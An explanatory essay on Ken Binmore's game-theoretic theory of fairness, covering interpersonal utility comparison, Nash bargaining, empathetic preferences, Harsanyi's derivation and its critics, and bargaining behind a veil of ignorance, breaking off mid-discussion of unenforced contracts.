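# Empathetic preferences and the evolution of interpersonal comparison rates: Ken Binmore's theory of fairness

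## Why do fair divisions need a way to compare people's gains?

Ken Binmore, a British economist, used game theory and the theory of evolution to try to explain how people come to agree that one way of sharing something is fair and another is not. He set out this theory of fairness in two volumes, *Playing Fair* (1994) and *Just Playing* (1998), and condensed them in *Natural Justice* (2005). The theory addresses the interpersonal comparison of utility, an old problem in economics and moral philosophy about what grounds anyone has for saying that one person's gain outweighs another's loss.

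Most people compare people's gains without much thought. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, John Harsanyi (2008), an economist on whose work Binmore builds, imagines someone with a spare ticket for a Mozart concert who wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. Many economists and philosophers have doubted that this comparison means anything, because people can observe only their own minds. Lionel Robbins made this argument most influentially in 1932. Harsanyi thought the doubt was exaggerated for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, but he took it more seriously for things like a taste for esoteric abstract art, where an outsider may be unable to tell great enjoyment from self-deception. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Binmore (2009) agrees with Harsanyi that if nobody can compare utilities, there is very little left to discuss in rational ethics.

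### What a util is

Economists once used "utility" for something like pleasure. In the modern theory it is a number that represents a person's choices, including choices between gambles. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in a few respects chooses as though maximising the average value of some quantity, which they called utility. The person must be able to rank any two prospects, and if they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C. If they rank a prospect between two others, they must find some gamble on those two as good as the middle one. If a prospect inside a gamble is replaced with one they find equally good, they must find the new gamble as good as the old one.

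The proof also shows how to measure utility. Suppose Eve can have anywhere from zero to twelve units of food, where nothing has a utility of 0 and twelve units have a utility of 1. The utility of any amount in between is the chance of winning all twelve units, and otherwise nothing, that Eve finds exactly as good as having that amount for sure. If she would just as soon have three units for certain as toss a coin for all twelve, then three units have a utility of one half. Adam might want six units before he gave up the same coin toss. The numbers record only that Eve is more cautious than Adam about gambling with food, not which of them is hungrier. The method also assumes nothing about motives. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) stresses that people need not be selfish to have utilities, so long as they pursue their ends consistently.

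The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Nash (1950) states in *The Bargaining Problem* that if a function u represents someone's choices, so does au + b, for any b and any positive a. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes. A physicist can find out how the degrees convert by putting two thermometers in the same water, but there is no equivalent test for converting Adam's units of utility into Eve's.

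Differences in one person's utility have a meaning, which Harsanyi shows how to reveal with gambles. Eve is indifferent between three units for certain and a coin toss for nothing or twelve, so going from nothing to three raises her utility as much as going from three to twelve. No such test compares gains between people. Eve may choose between more food for herself and more for Adam, but her choice shows only how much she cares about Adam, measured in her own utils. All the choices the two of them would ever make would still not reveal a rate at which his utils exchange for hers.

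Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls raised a different objection, that utilities of this kind express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral weight. Harsanyi disputes this, but anyone who wants utils to measure welfare has to answer it. Binmore doesn't need to at first, because he uses utils to describe what people would choose and what bargains they would strike.

### Three rules for sharing twelve units of food

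Suppose Adam and Eve have the twelve units to share. Adam's utility is the amount he gets, and Eve's is the square root of the amount she gets. Her utility fits her coin toss, since the square root of three is half the square root of twelve. Both get zero if they fail to agree.

The *feasible set* contains all the pairs of utilities (xA, xE) that they could reach together. Nash assumes that this set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because two people can always draw lots between two agreements. If they don't agree, they get the *disagreement point*, s = (sA, sE), which is (0, 0) here. Binmore, following Thomas Hobbes, also calls this point the state of nature. An agreement is *efficient* if neither person can gain without a loss to the other. Every division of the food that wastes nothing is efficient, so the efficient pairs satisfy xA =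 12 − xE².

Which of them should Adam and Eve choose? Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, works with three rules. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible pair, among those that leave neither person worse off than at s, that maximises the product of the two gains:

(xA − sA)(xE − sE)

The other two rules need a pair of positive numbers, the *social indices* wA and wE, by which one divides Adam's and Eve's utils before comparing them. The *weighted utilitarian solution* is the feasible pair that maximises

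xA/wA + xE/wE

and the *egalitarian solution*, also known as the proportional solution, is the efficient pair at which

(xA − sA)/wA = (xE − sE)/wE.

Only the ratio wA/wE matters. It is the *rate of comparison*, the number of Adam's utils that count as much as one of Eve's.

Someone who knows nothing about Adam and Eve might set both indices to one. The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of utils, then gives Adam 11.75 units of food and Eve 0.25. Each unit of food adds one util for Adam, and food adds utils for Eve faster than that only until she has a quarter of a unit. The egalitarian rule gives Adam 3 units and Eve 9, so each gets 3 utils.

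Multiplying all of Eve's utility numbers by four changes none of her choices, so she is still indifferent between three units and the coin toss. But both rules now give Adam 8 and Eve 4. With a multiplier of six, the rules disagree again, and the one that originally gave Eve the larger share now gives her the smaller one.

| Eve's utility from e units | Utilitarian (Adam, Eve) | Egalitarian (Adam, Eve) | Nash (Adam, Eve) |
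|---|---|---|---|
| √e | 11.75, 0.25 | 3, 9 | 8, 4 |
| 4√e | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |
| 6√e | 3, 9 | about 9.5, 2.5 | 8, 4 |

Eve herself is the same in every row, but her share rises from a quarter of a unit to nine units under the utilitarian rule and falls from nine to about two and a half under the egalitarian rule. Multiplying her utils by four has the same effect as setting wE at a quarter of wA, which is a rate of comparison of four. Setting the indices equal therefore also picks a rate, one that depends on the arbitrary unit used for Eve's scale. Moving the zero of her scale doesn't change the division under either rule, because the disagreement point moves with it, leaving her gains the same, and the utilitarian sum changes by the same amount for every division.

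All three rules agree at a multiplier of four, and the possibility of such agreement is important in Binmore's theory. Binmore (1998) argues in *Egalitarianism versus Utilitarianism* that utilitarians and egalitarians would recommend the same policy under some standard of comparison. He therefore thinks it pointless for them to argue about policy before they have said how they compare people.

A small index also has opposite effects under the two rules. Binmore divides by the index, so a small one makes each of Eve's utils count for more. A utilitarian therefore gives her more food, while an egalitarian, who wants the corrected gains to be equal, gives her less because she needs less to draw level. In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, Ślepowroński says that a large index helps people under the utilitarian rule and a small one helps them under the egalitarian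 rule. This reverses Binmore's statement only because Ślepowroński multiplies by the indices where Binmore divides.

He also reproduces an example from *Natural Justice* in which the disagreement point is not zero. Adam and Eve must choose one of ten meeting places, and they get 4 and 2 if they fail to meet. Place six gives them 28 and 26, a gain of 24 each, so it is the egalitarian choice at equal indices. Place eight gives them 40 and 18, the largest sum. Place seven gives them 34 and 22, the largest product of gains, so it is the Nash choice. Doubling all of Eve's payoffs moves the largest sum from place eight to place three, where Adam gets only 16, but leaves the Nash choice at place seven.

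Doubling Eve's numbers doubles every product, so the division with the largest product stays the same. Nash derived the rule of maximizing the product from assumptions about what two fully rational bargainers of equal skill would do. He assumed that they waste nothing, that they gain equally when their situation is symmetric, and that if they would pick some bargain out of a large set, they would still pick it after losing some of the other options. To apply his proof to the food, we can measure Adam's utils in units of 8 and Eve's original utils in units of 2, so that the division of 8 and 4 becomes the point (1, 1). Every other feasible pair then adds up to less than 2. All the feasible pairs therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set of bargains that stops at the line where the two utilities add up to 2. In that set, Adam and Eve would choose (1, 1), because it is the only point that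 gives them equal gains and wastes nothing. It is still available when we remove the bargains that twelve units of food cannot provide, so they still choose it.

Fair divisions still need a way to compare people's gains, even though Nash's rule does without one. Binmore reads the rule as a prediction of what rational people would settle on face to face, each using whatever bargaining power they have. Such a prediction leaves out much of what people want a fair division to take into account. In this example, Adam gets twice as much as Eve solely because she is more cautious about gambles. Whether Eve grew the food or has gone without for two days makes no difference unless it changes the gambles she would accept or what each of them gets if they don't agree. Someone who thinks her need should count for more has begun to talk about a rate of comparison.

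### The original position

One well-known way to decide what is fair is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. Rawls, an American political philosopher, called this standpoint the *original position* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A *veil of ignorance* hides from the parties their talents, their place in society and their ideas of a good life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls held that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would then accept economic inequalities only where these benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He called this last rule the difference principle. Harsanyi had used the same device earlier and reached a utilitarian conclusion. His parties assume they have an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility, which leads them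 to choose the highest average utility, as *Original Position Arguments* explains. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* reports that much of the later discussion concerns whether Rawls can plausibly deny the parties those probabilities.

Harsanyi's conclusion and Rawls's both require comparisons between people, but of different kinds. Harsanyi points out that adding utilities requires expressing them in the same units. Finding the worst-off person requires comparing levels of utility, at least if being worse off means having less utility (Rawls later used shares of "primary goods" instead). Binmore sides with Harsanyi on the decision theory but thinks Rawls had the better sense of the outcome. Binmore's egalitarian solution applies Rawls's rule to each person's gain over the disagreement point, divided by that person's index. He argues that whether people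 reach that solution or the utilitarian one depends on whether an outside power enforces what they agreed behind the veil.

### Fairness as a way of choosing an equilibrium

Rawls and Harsanyi offered the original position as a guide to what is just. Binmore thinks that people already use something like it, mostly without noticing, when they decide who goes through a door first or how much of a popular dish each person takes. To explain why, he starts with the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which Adam and Eve each choose between two strategies, dove and hawk. Adam's payoff comes first in each cell.

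| | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays dove | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Adam plays hawk | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Adam and Eve each get more from playing hawk, whatever the other does. Both playing hawk is therefore the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. Binmore gives two reasons to care about such equilibria. First, if rational players read a book that recommended any other combination, at least one of them would have a reason to ignore it. Second, an evolutionary process that always moves towards better replies can stop only at an equilibrium, so the idea also applies to creatures that don't reason.

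Many writers have looked for an argument that rational people would play dove here. Binmore rejects these attempts because he thinks the single Prisoners' Dilemma is a bad model of human life, in which people meet again. Suppose the game repeats indefinitely, and Adam and Eve each play dove until the other plays hawk, then play hawk forever. If Adam cheats, he gains one util today (3 instead of 2) and loses one in every later round (1 instead of 2). If he values a util in the next round at a fraction δ of a util now, his later losses total δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as much as today's gain whenever δ is one half or more. A reasonably patient Adam therefore keeps playing dove without being forced to.

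Several game theorists independently found the general result, known as the *folk theorem*, in the early 1950s. Adam's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff Eve can hold him to when he replies as well as he can. In the Prisoners' Dilemma it is 1. According to the theorem, any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff on average is an equilibrium outcome of the indefinitely repeated game, provided that the players are patient enough and can monitor each other.

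Cooperation is thus possible, but in many different ways. If Adam plays hawk and Eve plays dove in every fourth round, and both play dove in the other three, Adam averages 2.25 and Eve 1.5. Eve may resent this arrangement, but she keeps to it because she would average only 1 if she deviated and both then played hawk forever. The arrangement is also efficient, because nothing would make Eve better off without making Adam worse off. The same is true of the reverse arrangement and of infinitely many in between. Adam and Eve both want an efficient equilibrium but disagree about which one, and being rational doesn't help them choose. A leader could choose for them, but Binmore holds that the foraging bands in which humans evolved had no leaders, and that fairness evolved as a way to make the choice.

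*Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006) objects to this argument on the grounds that the equilibria of the folk theorem lack dynamic stability in games with several players, although it describes Binmore's reliance on the theorem as more tactical than strategic. The objection doesn't apply to Adam and Eve, but it may apply to a foraging band, which has more than two members. The economist Robert Sugden, in a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, doubts that fairness is what selects the equilibrium. Drivers at a crossroads need to know who goes first, and in Sugden's experience it is whoever got there first. That rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and use, and it doesn't involve a veil of ignorance. Binmore accepts that conventions develop gradually in this way, but still holds that norms of fairness have a special structure, the one that Rawls and Harsanyi described.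 The folk theorem can't settle this disagreement, since it establishes only that some means of selecting an equilibrium is needed.

Even if Binmore is right, fairness needs an input that the game does not supply. If both playing hawk is the disagreement point, the egalitarian rule with equal indices picks 2 for each. But in the lopsided arrangement Adam gains 1.25 over the disagreement point and Eve gains 0.5, so the same rule picks that arrangement if Adam's index is two and a half times Eve's. Binmore says that the indices are undetermined at this stage. Formal work on the egalitarian rule had already met the same gap. Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, proved that four conditions, one of them about sequences of bargaining problems, together force a solution to equalise gains on some scales of utility, but they do not determine which scales. Ehud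 Kalai showed in the same year that people might keep their gains in fixed proportions from one bargain to the next. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* quotes his further remark that "a more difficult problem is to find what these proportions should be". Harsanyi had argued that anyone who can rank being Adam in one situation against being Eve in another already has such a proportion in mind. Binmore has to explain how people come to have it, and why Adam and Eve should both have the same one.

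## What is an empathetic preference, and how does it give a rate of comparison?

Suppose Eve has some bread and Adam has some wine. Adam's *personal preferences* rank the things that might happen to him, so they determine whether he would swap his wine for bread. An *empathetic preference* ranks pairs of a person and a situation. Adam expresses one when he says he would rather be Eve with the bread than himself with the wine. Being Eve includes having her tastes, so if Adam hates bread and Eve loves it, he has to imagine enjoying it as she does.

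The economist William Vickrey, who developed a version of the original position independently of Harsanyi, did not account for differences in people's tastes. Hammond (2013) explains in *Extending the Original Position* that Vickrey pictured a potential immigrant who has an equal chance of landing in the circumstances of each member of a society, and who judges all those circumstances by his own tastes. Hammond gives the example of a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fan who must go to a match together. An immigrant who loved cricket would see no harm in sending them both to a cricket match, but Harsanyi's observer has to consider what an afternoon of cricket is like for someone who can't make sense of it.

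Empathy in this sense differs from sympathy. A sympathetic Adam wants Eve to do well and may give up some of his wine to help her, while an empathetic Adam can say which of the two positions he would rather be in, even if he cares nothing for her. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in which someone sees a child about to fall down a well. Sympathy is concern for the child, whereas empathy is feeling what one imagines the child feels, which a person can do while remaining indifferent or even enjoying the child's fear. Economists have confused matters by calling empathy "extended sympathy". Philosophers mostly write of "extended preferences", and their debate about these also applies to Binmore's empathetic preferences.

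A rate of comparison needs a judgement about both people's positions. Sympathy doesn't supply one, because Adam's gifts to Eve show only how much he cares about her, although such comparisons may have begun with concern for relatives. People seem to make these judgements without much trouble. *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) describes two children, also called Adam and Eve, who want different soups for lunch but agree about how much each has at stake. Both accept that Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and doesn't mind chowder.

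### Harsanyi's derivation

Harsanyi showed how to derive a number from judgements like these. His observer, who may be Adam, Eve or anyone else, can rank gambles as well as certainties. For example, the observer might compare being Adam with five units of food for certain to a gamble that gives an even chance of being Adam with eight units or Eve with one. If the rankings satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency requirements, some utility function v represents them. Here v(Adam, a) is the observer's utility of being Adam with a units of food, and v(Eve, e) is the observer's utility of being Eve with e units.

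He then assumes that an observer who imagines being Eve adopts her preferences. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance. Since Eve is indifferent between having three units of food and tossing a coin for twelve, the observer must be indifferent between being Eve with three units and being Eve about to toss the coin, regardless of how he would feel about such a toss in his own life.

It follows that v(Eve, e) and Eve's personal utility uE(e) represent the same preferences over the same gambles. Two functions that do this can differ only in their zero and their unit. The same holds for Adam, so

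v(Adam, a) = αA + ρA uA(a)

v(Eve, e) = αE + ρE uE(e)

where ρA and ρE are positive. One more util for Adam adds ρA to the observer's utility, and one more util for Eve adds ρE. The observer therefore treats one of Eve's utils as worth ρE/ρA of Adam's, which is a rate of comparison. The social indices are the same numbers turned upside down, with wA = 1/ρA and wE = 1/ρE.

This removes the arbitrariness that came from setting the indices equal. If we multiply all of Eve's utility numbers by four, ρE falls to a quarter, because the observer's judgement about being Eve has not changed. The rate might change from 4 to 1, but the division of the food stays the same. If the observer changes his own scale instead, both ρs change in the same proportion, so the rate does not change.

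### What a rate of four says

In the food example, Eve's own utility is the square root of her share. An observer with a rate of four can use v(Adam, a) = a and v(Eve, e) = 4√e. Moving Eve from one unit of food to four gives her one more util, which this observer values as much as giving Adam four more units of food.

We could find this rate by offering gambles. Suppose the observer has an even chance of being Adam or Eve and must choose between two divisions of food. One gives each four units, and the other gives Adam eight and Eve one. Both give the observer an average utility of 6, so he is indifferent. An observer with a rate of 6 would get an average of 8 from the first division and 7 from the second, so he would choose the first.

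With these formulas, being Eve with one, four or nine units is exactly as good as being Adam with four, eight or twelve. Such comparisons of level depend on both the rate and the αs, which fix the zeros. To set the αs, the observer has to find some situation that is equally good or bad whoever is in it. The formulas set both αs to zero, which makes going without food that situation. Someone who thought it worse to be Eve with nothing than Adam with nothing might subtract 2 from every v(Eve, e). Being Eve with four units would then be as good as being Adam with six, but an extra util for Eve would still be worth four for Adam, so the utilitarian and egalitarian divisions would stay the same.

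Hammond uses non-existence as the common reference point and gives it a utility of zero for everyone. Following Prasanta Pattanaik's 1968 critique, he stresses that this does not determine the ρs. An observer could even make one person a dictator by making everyone else's ρ small enough. Hammond's remedy is to let the observer also choose the chances of becoming each person. Choices that change these chances can reveal the αs, which stay hidden when every option carries an even chance of being Adam or Eve because they then add the same amount to each option.

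Binmore uses the rate to describe how people trade off one person's gains against another's. It does not show that one of Eve's utils contains four times as much well-being as one of Adam's. Harsanyi did take differences in v to measure differences in well-being, but Adler objects that an observer might be cautious about gambling with well-being itself, in which case differences in v would not measure it. Binmore's use of the rate does not require him to settle this dispute.

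### Why would two people have the same rate?

So far the rate belongs to a single observer. Consistency and the principle of acceptance require both ρs to be positive but do not determine their ratio, so Adam might have a rate of four and Eve a rate of six. Eve's rate would give her more food than Adam's rate would under the utilitarian rule, and less under the egalitarian one. They could therefore agree on a rule and still disagree about how to divide the food.

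Harsanyi thought that people with enough information would have the same rate. He sketched the argument in Harsanyi (1955) and gave it in full in a 1977 book. Everyone's tastes have causes, such as genes and upbringing, which work according to psychological laws. If one observer prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet, something must have made them different. Harsanyi proposed to include those causes in the description of the lives. Both observers would then compare the same combinations of life, tastes and causes under the same laws, and he concluded that they would rank them the same way. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm made a similar argument. Arrow also expected agreement, provided that the list of goods included everything that affects satisfaction, even a person's ability to enjoy wine.

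In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993), a philosopher who was then in an economics department, shows where this goes wrong. He imagines someone whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. If t is the person's age, c the amount of comfort and e the amount of excitement, the utility function might be

(t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Dividing by t/100 gives another function,

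log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which represents exactly the same preferences at every age. Take someone who has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. Between the ages of twenty and fifty, the value of the first function rises from 3.77 to 3.89, while the value of the second falls from 18.85 to 7.78. Neither change tells us whether this person would like to be older. Age is in the formula because it shapes the preferences, and the formula contains no preferences about age itself.

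Harsanyi's psychological laws would also supply one formula for everybody, in which the observer's history is a cause of the preference and the lives being compared are its objects. But such a formula contains a separate ranking for each history and doesn't determine which ranking is right. Broome gives himself as an example. He would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's tastes, because he values contributions to knowledge. He knows that he would not value them if he were a financial adviser, but he does now, and he expects the adviser to have the opposite preference. Describing the causes of both preferences in more detail would not change either one.

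Hammond suggests one could construct a space of "ethical types" in which a person's type is both a cause and an object of preference. Broome had already allowed for things that play both roles. For example, an observer's education may shape his preferences and also be something he has preferences about. But his own education still influences how he ranks other people's, so Hammond's suggestion doesn't by itself bring two observers into agreement.

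Broome also finds a different argument in Harsanyi and Arrow. If I took on all of Eve's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would remain. How good it would be for me to be Eve is then how good it is for Eve to be Eve, which must be the same for every observer. Broome accepts this but rejects the next step, that rational, well-informed people always prefer the better life. He doubts that there is a fact about whether an academic's life is better than a financial adviser's, so two people can weigh knowledge and luxury differently without either being mistaken. He is sure that we can compare people's well-being but thinks the comparison must rest on something other than preferences. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) treats this as a reason to give up the view that preferences are our only source of information about well-being.

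These strong objections to Harsanyi hardly affect Binmore, who lets rates differ from person to person and looks to social life to explain how they converge. Broome's analysis leaves room for this. If a complete list of causes determines a person's empathetic preferences, people shaped by the same causes will have the same preferences. A shared upbringing might then produce the agreement Harsanyi hoped to get from reflection, and Binmore proposes cultural evolution as the source. A shared rate would then hold for one society at one time, and people raised elsewhere could have another.

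Harsanyi's claim also assumes a great deal of information. Fontaine (2010) traces how Harsanyi's interests shifted between the 1950s and the mid-1960s, from what a social scientist doesn't know about people to what people don't know about each other. Binmore's question about the comparison rate is closer to the later interest, because it concerns what people in a society come to expect of one another.

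### Does the observer take over Eve's preferences?

The derivation needs the principle of acceptance to give even one observer a rate, whether or not anyone else shares it. Suppose Adam thinks Eve's caution about gambling with food is silly. When he imagines being Eve, he values every unit of food equally, so v(Eve, e) = e. Eve gains one util when she goes from nothing to one unit of food, another from one to four, and another from four to nine. Adam counts these gains as 1, 3 and 5, so no single number converts her utils into his.

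The philosophers Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that rational people can have preferences of this kind. They borrow two characters from Broome, Olga, who values intellectual achievement above high earnings, and Neil, who values high earnings more. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather be an academic even if she had those values herself. Neil, who does have them, would rather be a banker. Olga understands what it would be like to be Neil and has made no error of logic, but she doesn't endorse his ranking of his own possible lives.

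Harsanyi had defended the principle by comparing it to consumers' sovereignty, the idea that people's own preferences define their interests. Greaves and Lederman reply with an example of two diners, Quinn and Petra. Quinn can fully respect Petra's right to order the meat and still prefer that, if he were Petra and had her tastes, he would eat the fish. Pattanaik instead defended the principle by arguing that an observer can experience another person's situation only by becoming that person in imagination, and so must share that person's utility. But two people can imagine the same thing and react to it differently.

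Greaves and Lederman don't think the principle can simply be dropped by anyone who wants extended preferences to determine who is better off. We can put their argument in terms of a holiday. Adam and Eve each prefer the sea to the hills. Suppose that everyone, including the two of them, would nevertheless rather be Adam in the hills than Eve at the sea, and would rather be Eve in the hills than Adam at the sea. If each person's own preferences decide what is better for that person, and unanimous preferences decide the rest, then

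- Adam at the sea is better off than Adam in the hills,
- Adam in the hills is better off than Eve at the sea,
- Eve at the sea is better off than Eve in the hills, and
- Eve in the hills is better off than Adam at the sea.

This forms a cycle, so it can't be a ranking of how well off people are. The principle of acceptance would rule the case out, because Eve's preferences in the example imply that she would rather be Adam in the hills than Adam at the sea, and Adam himself prefers the reverse.

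If we try to save the principle by adding that rational, informed people never rank a worse life above a better one, then one rational person who disagrees with everyone else about two lives is enough to make those lives incomparable. A country of any size will usually contain such a person. The stronger requirement that rational preferences match the facts about well-being exactly restores agreement, but only by making the theory circular, since it uses what is better to explain which preferences are rational and then uses those preferences to explain what is better.

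Binmore avoids most of this because he isn't trying to say what well-being is. If the beliefs in Adam and Eve's society are circular, his theory can describe that awkward fact without contradicting itself. But he does need the principle of acceptance to describe what people do. His two formulas for fair division use constant indices, and if Adam judges Eve's gains by his own attitude to risk, he has no constant index to offer. People who misread what others want will make bad bargains with them, so we can expect some accuracy. This gives Adam a reason to predict Eve's choices correctly, but he might do that without adopting her preferences, just as Olga can predict Neil's choices without adopting his. Whether people adopt the other person's preferences when they judge what is fair is a question for psychologists. They probably do so only roughly, in which case the rate of comparison is also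 approximate.

### Can anyone prefer to be Eve?

Adler worries, more basically, that "being Eve" may not be a possible thing for Adam to prefer. He imagines Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, who has to compare a life Cleopatra might have led with one Shakespeare might have led. Sue could have been rich or poor, and perhaps even male. But if the rough time of someone's birth is essential to who they are, she could not have been born in the first century BC. She therefore seems to be choosing between two impossibilities.

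Adler considers several solutions and finds none satisfactory. Sue could ignore the attributes that she could not have had, but some of these may matter to how good the life was. She could compare only what the two lives felt like from inside, but then she would have to rank Shakespeare's life equal to that of a "Fakespeare" who had all the same experiences but wrote junk. She could think "I am Cleopatra", as an actor might, and treat the life as fiction. But people like things in fiction that they would not want in life. Sue might enjoy a story in which she becomes a drug addict and dies just as she has resolved to quit, and still prefer to live to eighty as a contented accountant. Finally, she could forget who she is, so that both lives would be open possibilities for her, but she would also lose information about herself that she needs to form a sound preference.

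Greaves and Lederman think the puzzle comes from describing the preference wrongly. They use an example from the philosopher John Perry, who sees that someone in a supermarket is spilling sugar but doesn't realise that it is him. He straightens the sack in his cart only when he thinks "I am making a mess". A thought about oneself as "I" is therefore different from a thought about a person with a certain name, and the same is true of preferences. Greaves and Lederman describe such preferences using pairs of a possible world and a person at its centre. When Adam wishes to be Eve with the bread, he ranks a world with Eve at its centre above a world with Adam at its centre. This doesn't require a world in which Adam is identical to Eve. Adam also doesn't have to forget who he is, just as a patient can prefer to get well while knowing she will stay ill.

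This seems to be a good answer to the objection that such preferences make no sense. Adler could still say that they are a poor guide to well-being, but that matters less to Binmore, who needs only that people make these judgements and act on them. When the two children are deciding about soup, one can see what the other has at stake without first settling which of their properties are essential.

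A more serious objection from Adler is that people can have an empathetic preference for reasons unconnected with anyone's well-being. He describes a population of five people whose incomes run from $20,000 to $100,000. A perfectly impartial observer might not care whether she was the poorest or the richest of them, because the distribution is the same either way. Another observer might prefer to be a wrongdoer who goes to prison over one who escapes, because he thinks wrongdoers ought to be punished. Moral views influence both rankings. Binmore wants to use empathetic preferences to explain how people judge what is fair, and the explanation would be circular if those preferences already contained judgements of fairness. He therefore needs observers who consider only how much they would want each position for themselves.

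Adler's solution is to replace empathy with sympathy. To compare two lives that Cleopatra might have led, the observer asks which he would want for her if he cared only about her. This requires no impossible change of identity, and concern for Cleopatra excludes reasons unrelated to her good. The method doesn't extend to comparisons between people, because nobody can care only about Maurice and only about Jean at the same time. Adler therefore has the observer judge directly which of the two is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that this judgement is a belief, not a preference, so it can't help anyone who wants to build comparisons out of preferences. It wouldn't help Binmore either, since he wants to explain where people's judgements about who gains more come from, and Adler assumes the observer can already make them.

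A remaining difficulty is that Adam will never get to choose whether to be Eve. Greaves and Lederman accept that extended preferences have no direct link to choice, but think they are still preferences in the everyday sense of the word. Binmore can't rely on that reply, because he uses utils to describe what people would choose. He has to find real choices that depend on people's empathetic preferences. He looks for them in how people share things. He thinks Adam and Eve decide who gets what as if neither knew which of the two they would turn out to be.

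## What would two people agree to behind a veil of ignorance?

When Adam and Eve step behind the veil, Binmore gives them new names, John and Oskar, after the founders of game theory. Adam is John and Eve is Oskar, but the two bargainers don't know this. Each thinks it equally likely that John will turn out to be Adam and Oskar Eve, or the reverse. They have to agree on a contract, which is a pair of utilities (xA, xE) from the feasible set. If they fail, Adam and Eve stay in the state of nature.

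Binmore works out this bargain in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark. Behind his thin veil, John and Oskar know what Adam wants and what Eve wants, but not which tastes are their own. They keep their empathetic preferences, and each knows the other's. Harsanyi's thicker veil hid people's empathetic preferences too, and he expected them to form new ones that would be the same for everybody. Binmore objects that nobody could work out what those new preferences would be, and that even if we could, we would have no reason to replace our present ones with them.

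In the next chapter of the volume, the philosopher Brian Skyrms considers where the even chance comes from. Suppose two people must agree how to divide a cake between A and B, and a referee will decide afterwards which of them is A. Someone who thinks the referee likes them might accept a split of 99 per cent to 1 per cent, while someone who thinks the referee hates them would insist on equal shares. Rawls objected that the parties behind the veil have no access to objective probabilities. Skyrms thinks this objection is confused, because Harsanyi makes the fair coin part of the imaginary situation, so the parties don't have to discover it.

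John therefore judges a contract by averaging over the two people he might become. With his own social indices, the average is

½(xA/wA) + ½(xE/wE).

Oskar does the same with his own indices. The constants αA and αE add the same amount to every contract, so they make no difference yet.

### If someone enforces the contract

Binmore first imagines an all-powerful, impartial and benign philosopher-king. The king has nothing of his own to give away and no opinions about who deserves what. He finds out what John and Oskar agreed and makes Adam and Eve keep to it.

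Suppose also that John and Oskar have the same rate of comparison because they grew up in the same culture. The formula then gives both of them the same number for any contract, so both want the contract with the largest xA/wA + xE/wE, which is the weighted utilitarian solution.

For example, suppose there are only two contracts. In empathetic units, which are each person's utils divided by that person's index, the first is worth 10 to Adam and 2 to Eve, and the second is worth 5 to each. John and Oskar choose the first because it gives them an average of 6, while the second gives them 5. When the veil lifts, Eve finds that she has 2, and the king enforces the contract.

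Unlike Harsanyi and Rawls, Binmore also allows a contract to depend on who turns out to be whom. John might demand terms that favour Adam if John is Adam and Eve if John is Eve. But he can gain from this only at Oskar's expense. Let M be the largest possible value of xA/wA + xE/wE. Whichever roles they draw, John's and Oskar's utilities add up to at most M, so their average utilities do too. The utilitarian contract gives each of them half of M on average. They would also be equally badly off if the talks failed, so Nash's theory predicts that they split M equally by agreeing to the utilitarian contract.

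### If their rates differ

Now suppose that John has a rate of four and Oskar a rate of six. They no longer rank contracts in the same way, and Binmore applies the Nash bargaining solution to their averages. He assumes that if they disagree, they simply go back to the state of nature. (Nash had a more elaborate theory in which bargainers choose their threats.)

Binmore reports that he knows of no neat formula for the resulting utilities, but we can calculate them for the food example. Let a be the amount Adam gets if John is Adam, and e the amount Eve gets if John is Eve. The averages are then

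John: ½a + ½ · 4√e

Oskar: ½ · 6√(12 − a) + ½(12 − e).

The product is largest when a and e are both about 6.2. Since John is in fact Adam, Adam gets about 6.2 units and Eve about 5.8. Under the utilitarian rule, Eve would have received 4 units at a shared rate of four and 9 units at a shared rate of six. Her 5.8 units under the bargain are what she would have received at a shared rate of about 4.8.

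If we swap the rates, so that Adam's is six and Eve's is four, their shares swap too. The bargainer with a rate of four gets about 6.2 units in either role, and the one with a rate of six gets about 5.8. The division therefore depends on who has which rate, even though the veil hides this from the bargainers. No single pair of indices describes what both of them think is fair, which is why Binmore needs cultural evolution to bring people's rates together.

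### If nobody enforces the contract

Binmore then removes the king. Suppose John and Oskar toss a coin for their roles under the contract worth 10 to Adam and 2 to Eve. Whoever becomes Eve gets 2, but another toss would be worth 6 on average. Binmore asks why the loser wouldn't call for a second toss, since nobody can make the first one final. The loser of that toss could then call for a third, and so on, because every toss leaves somebody with 2. Under the contract worth 5 to each, another toss would still give both of them 5, so neither has reason to ask for one.

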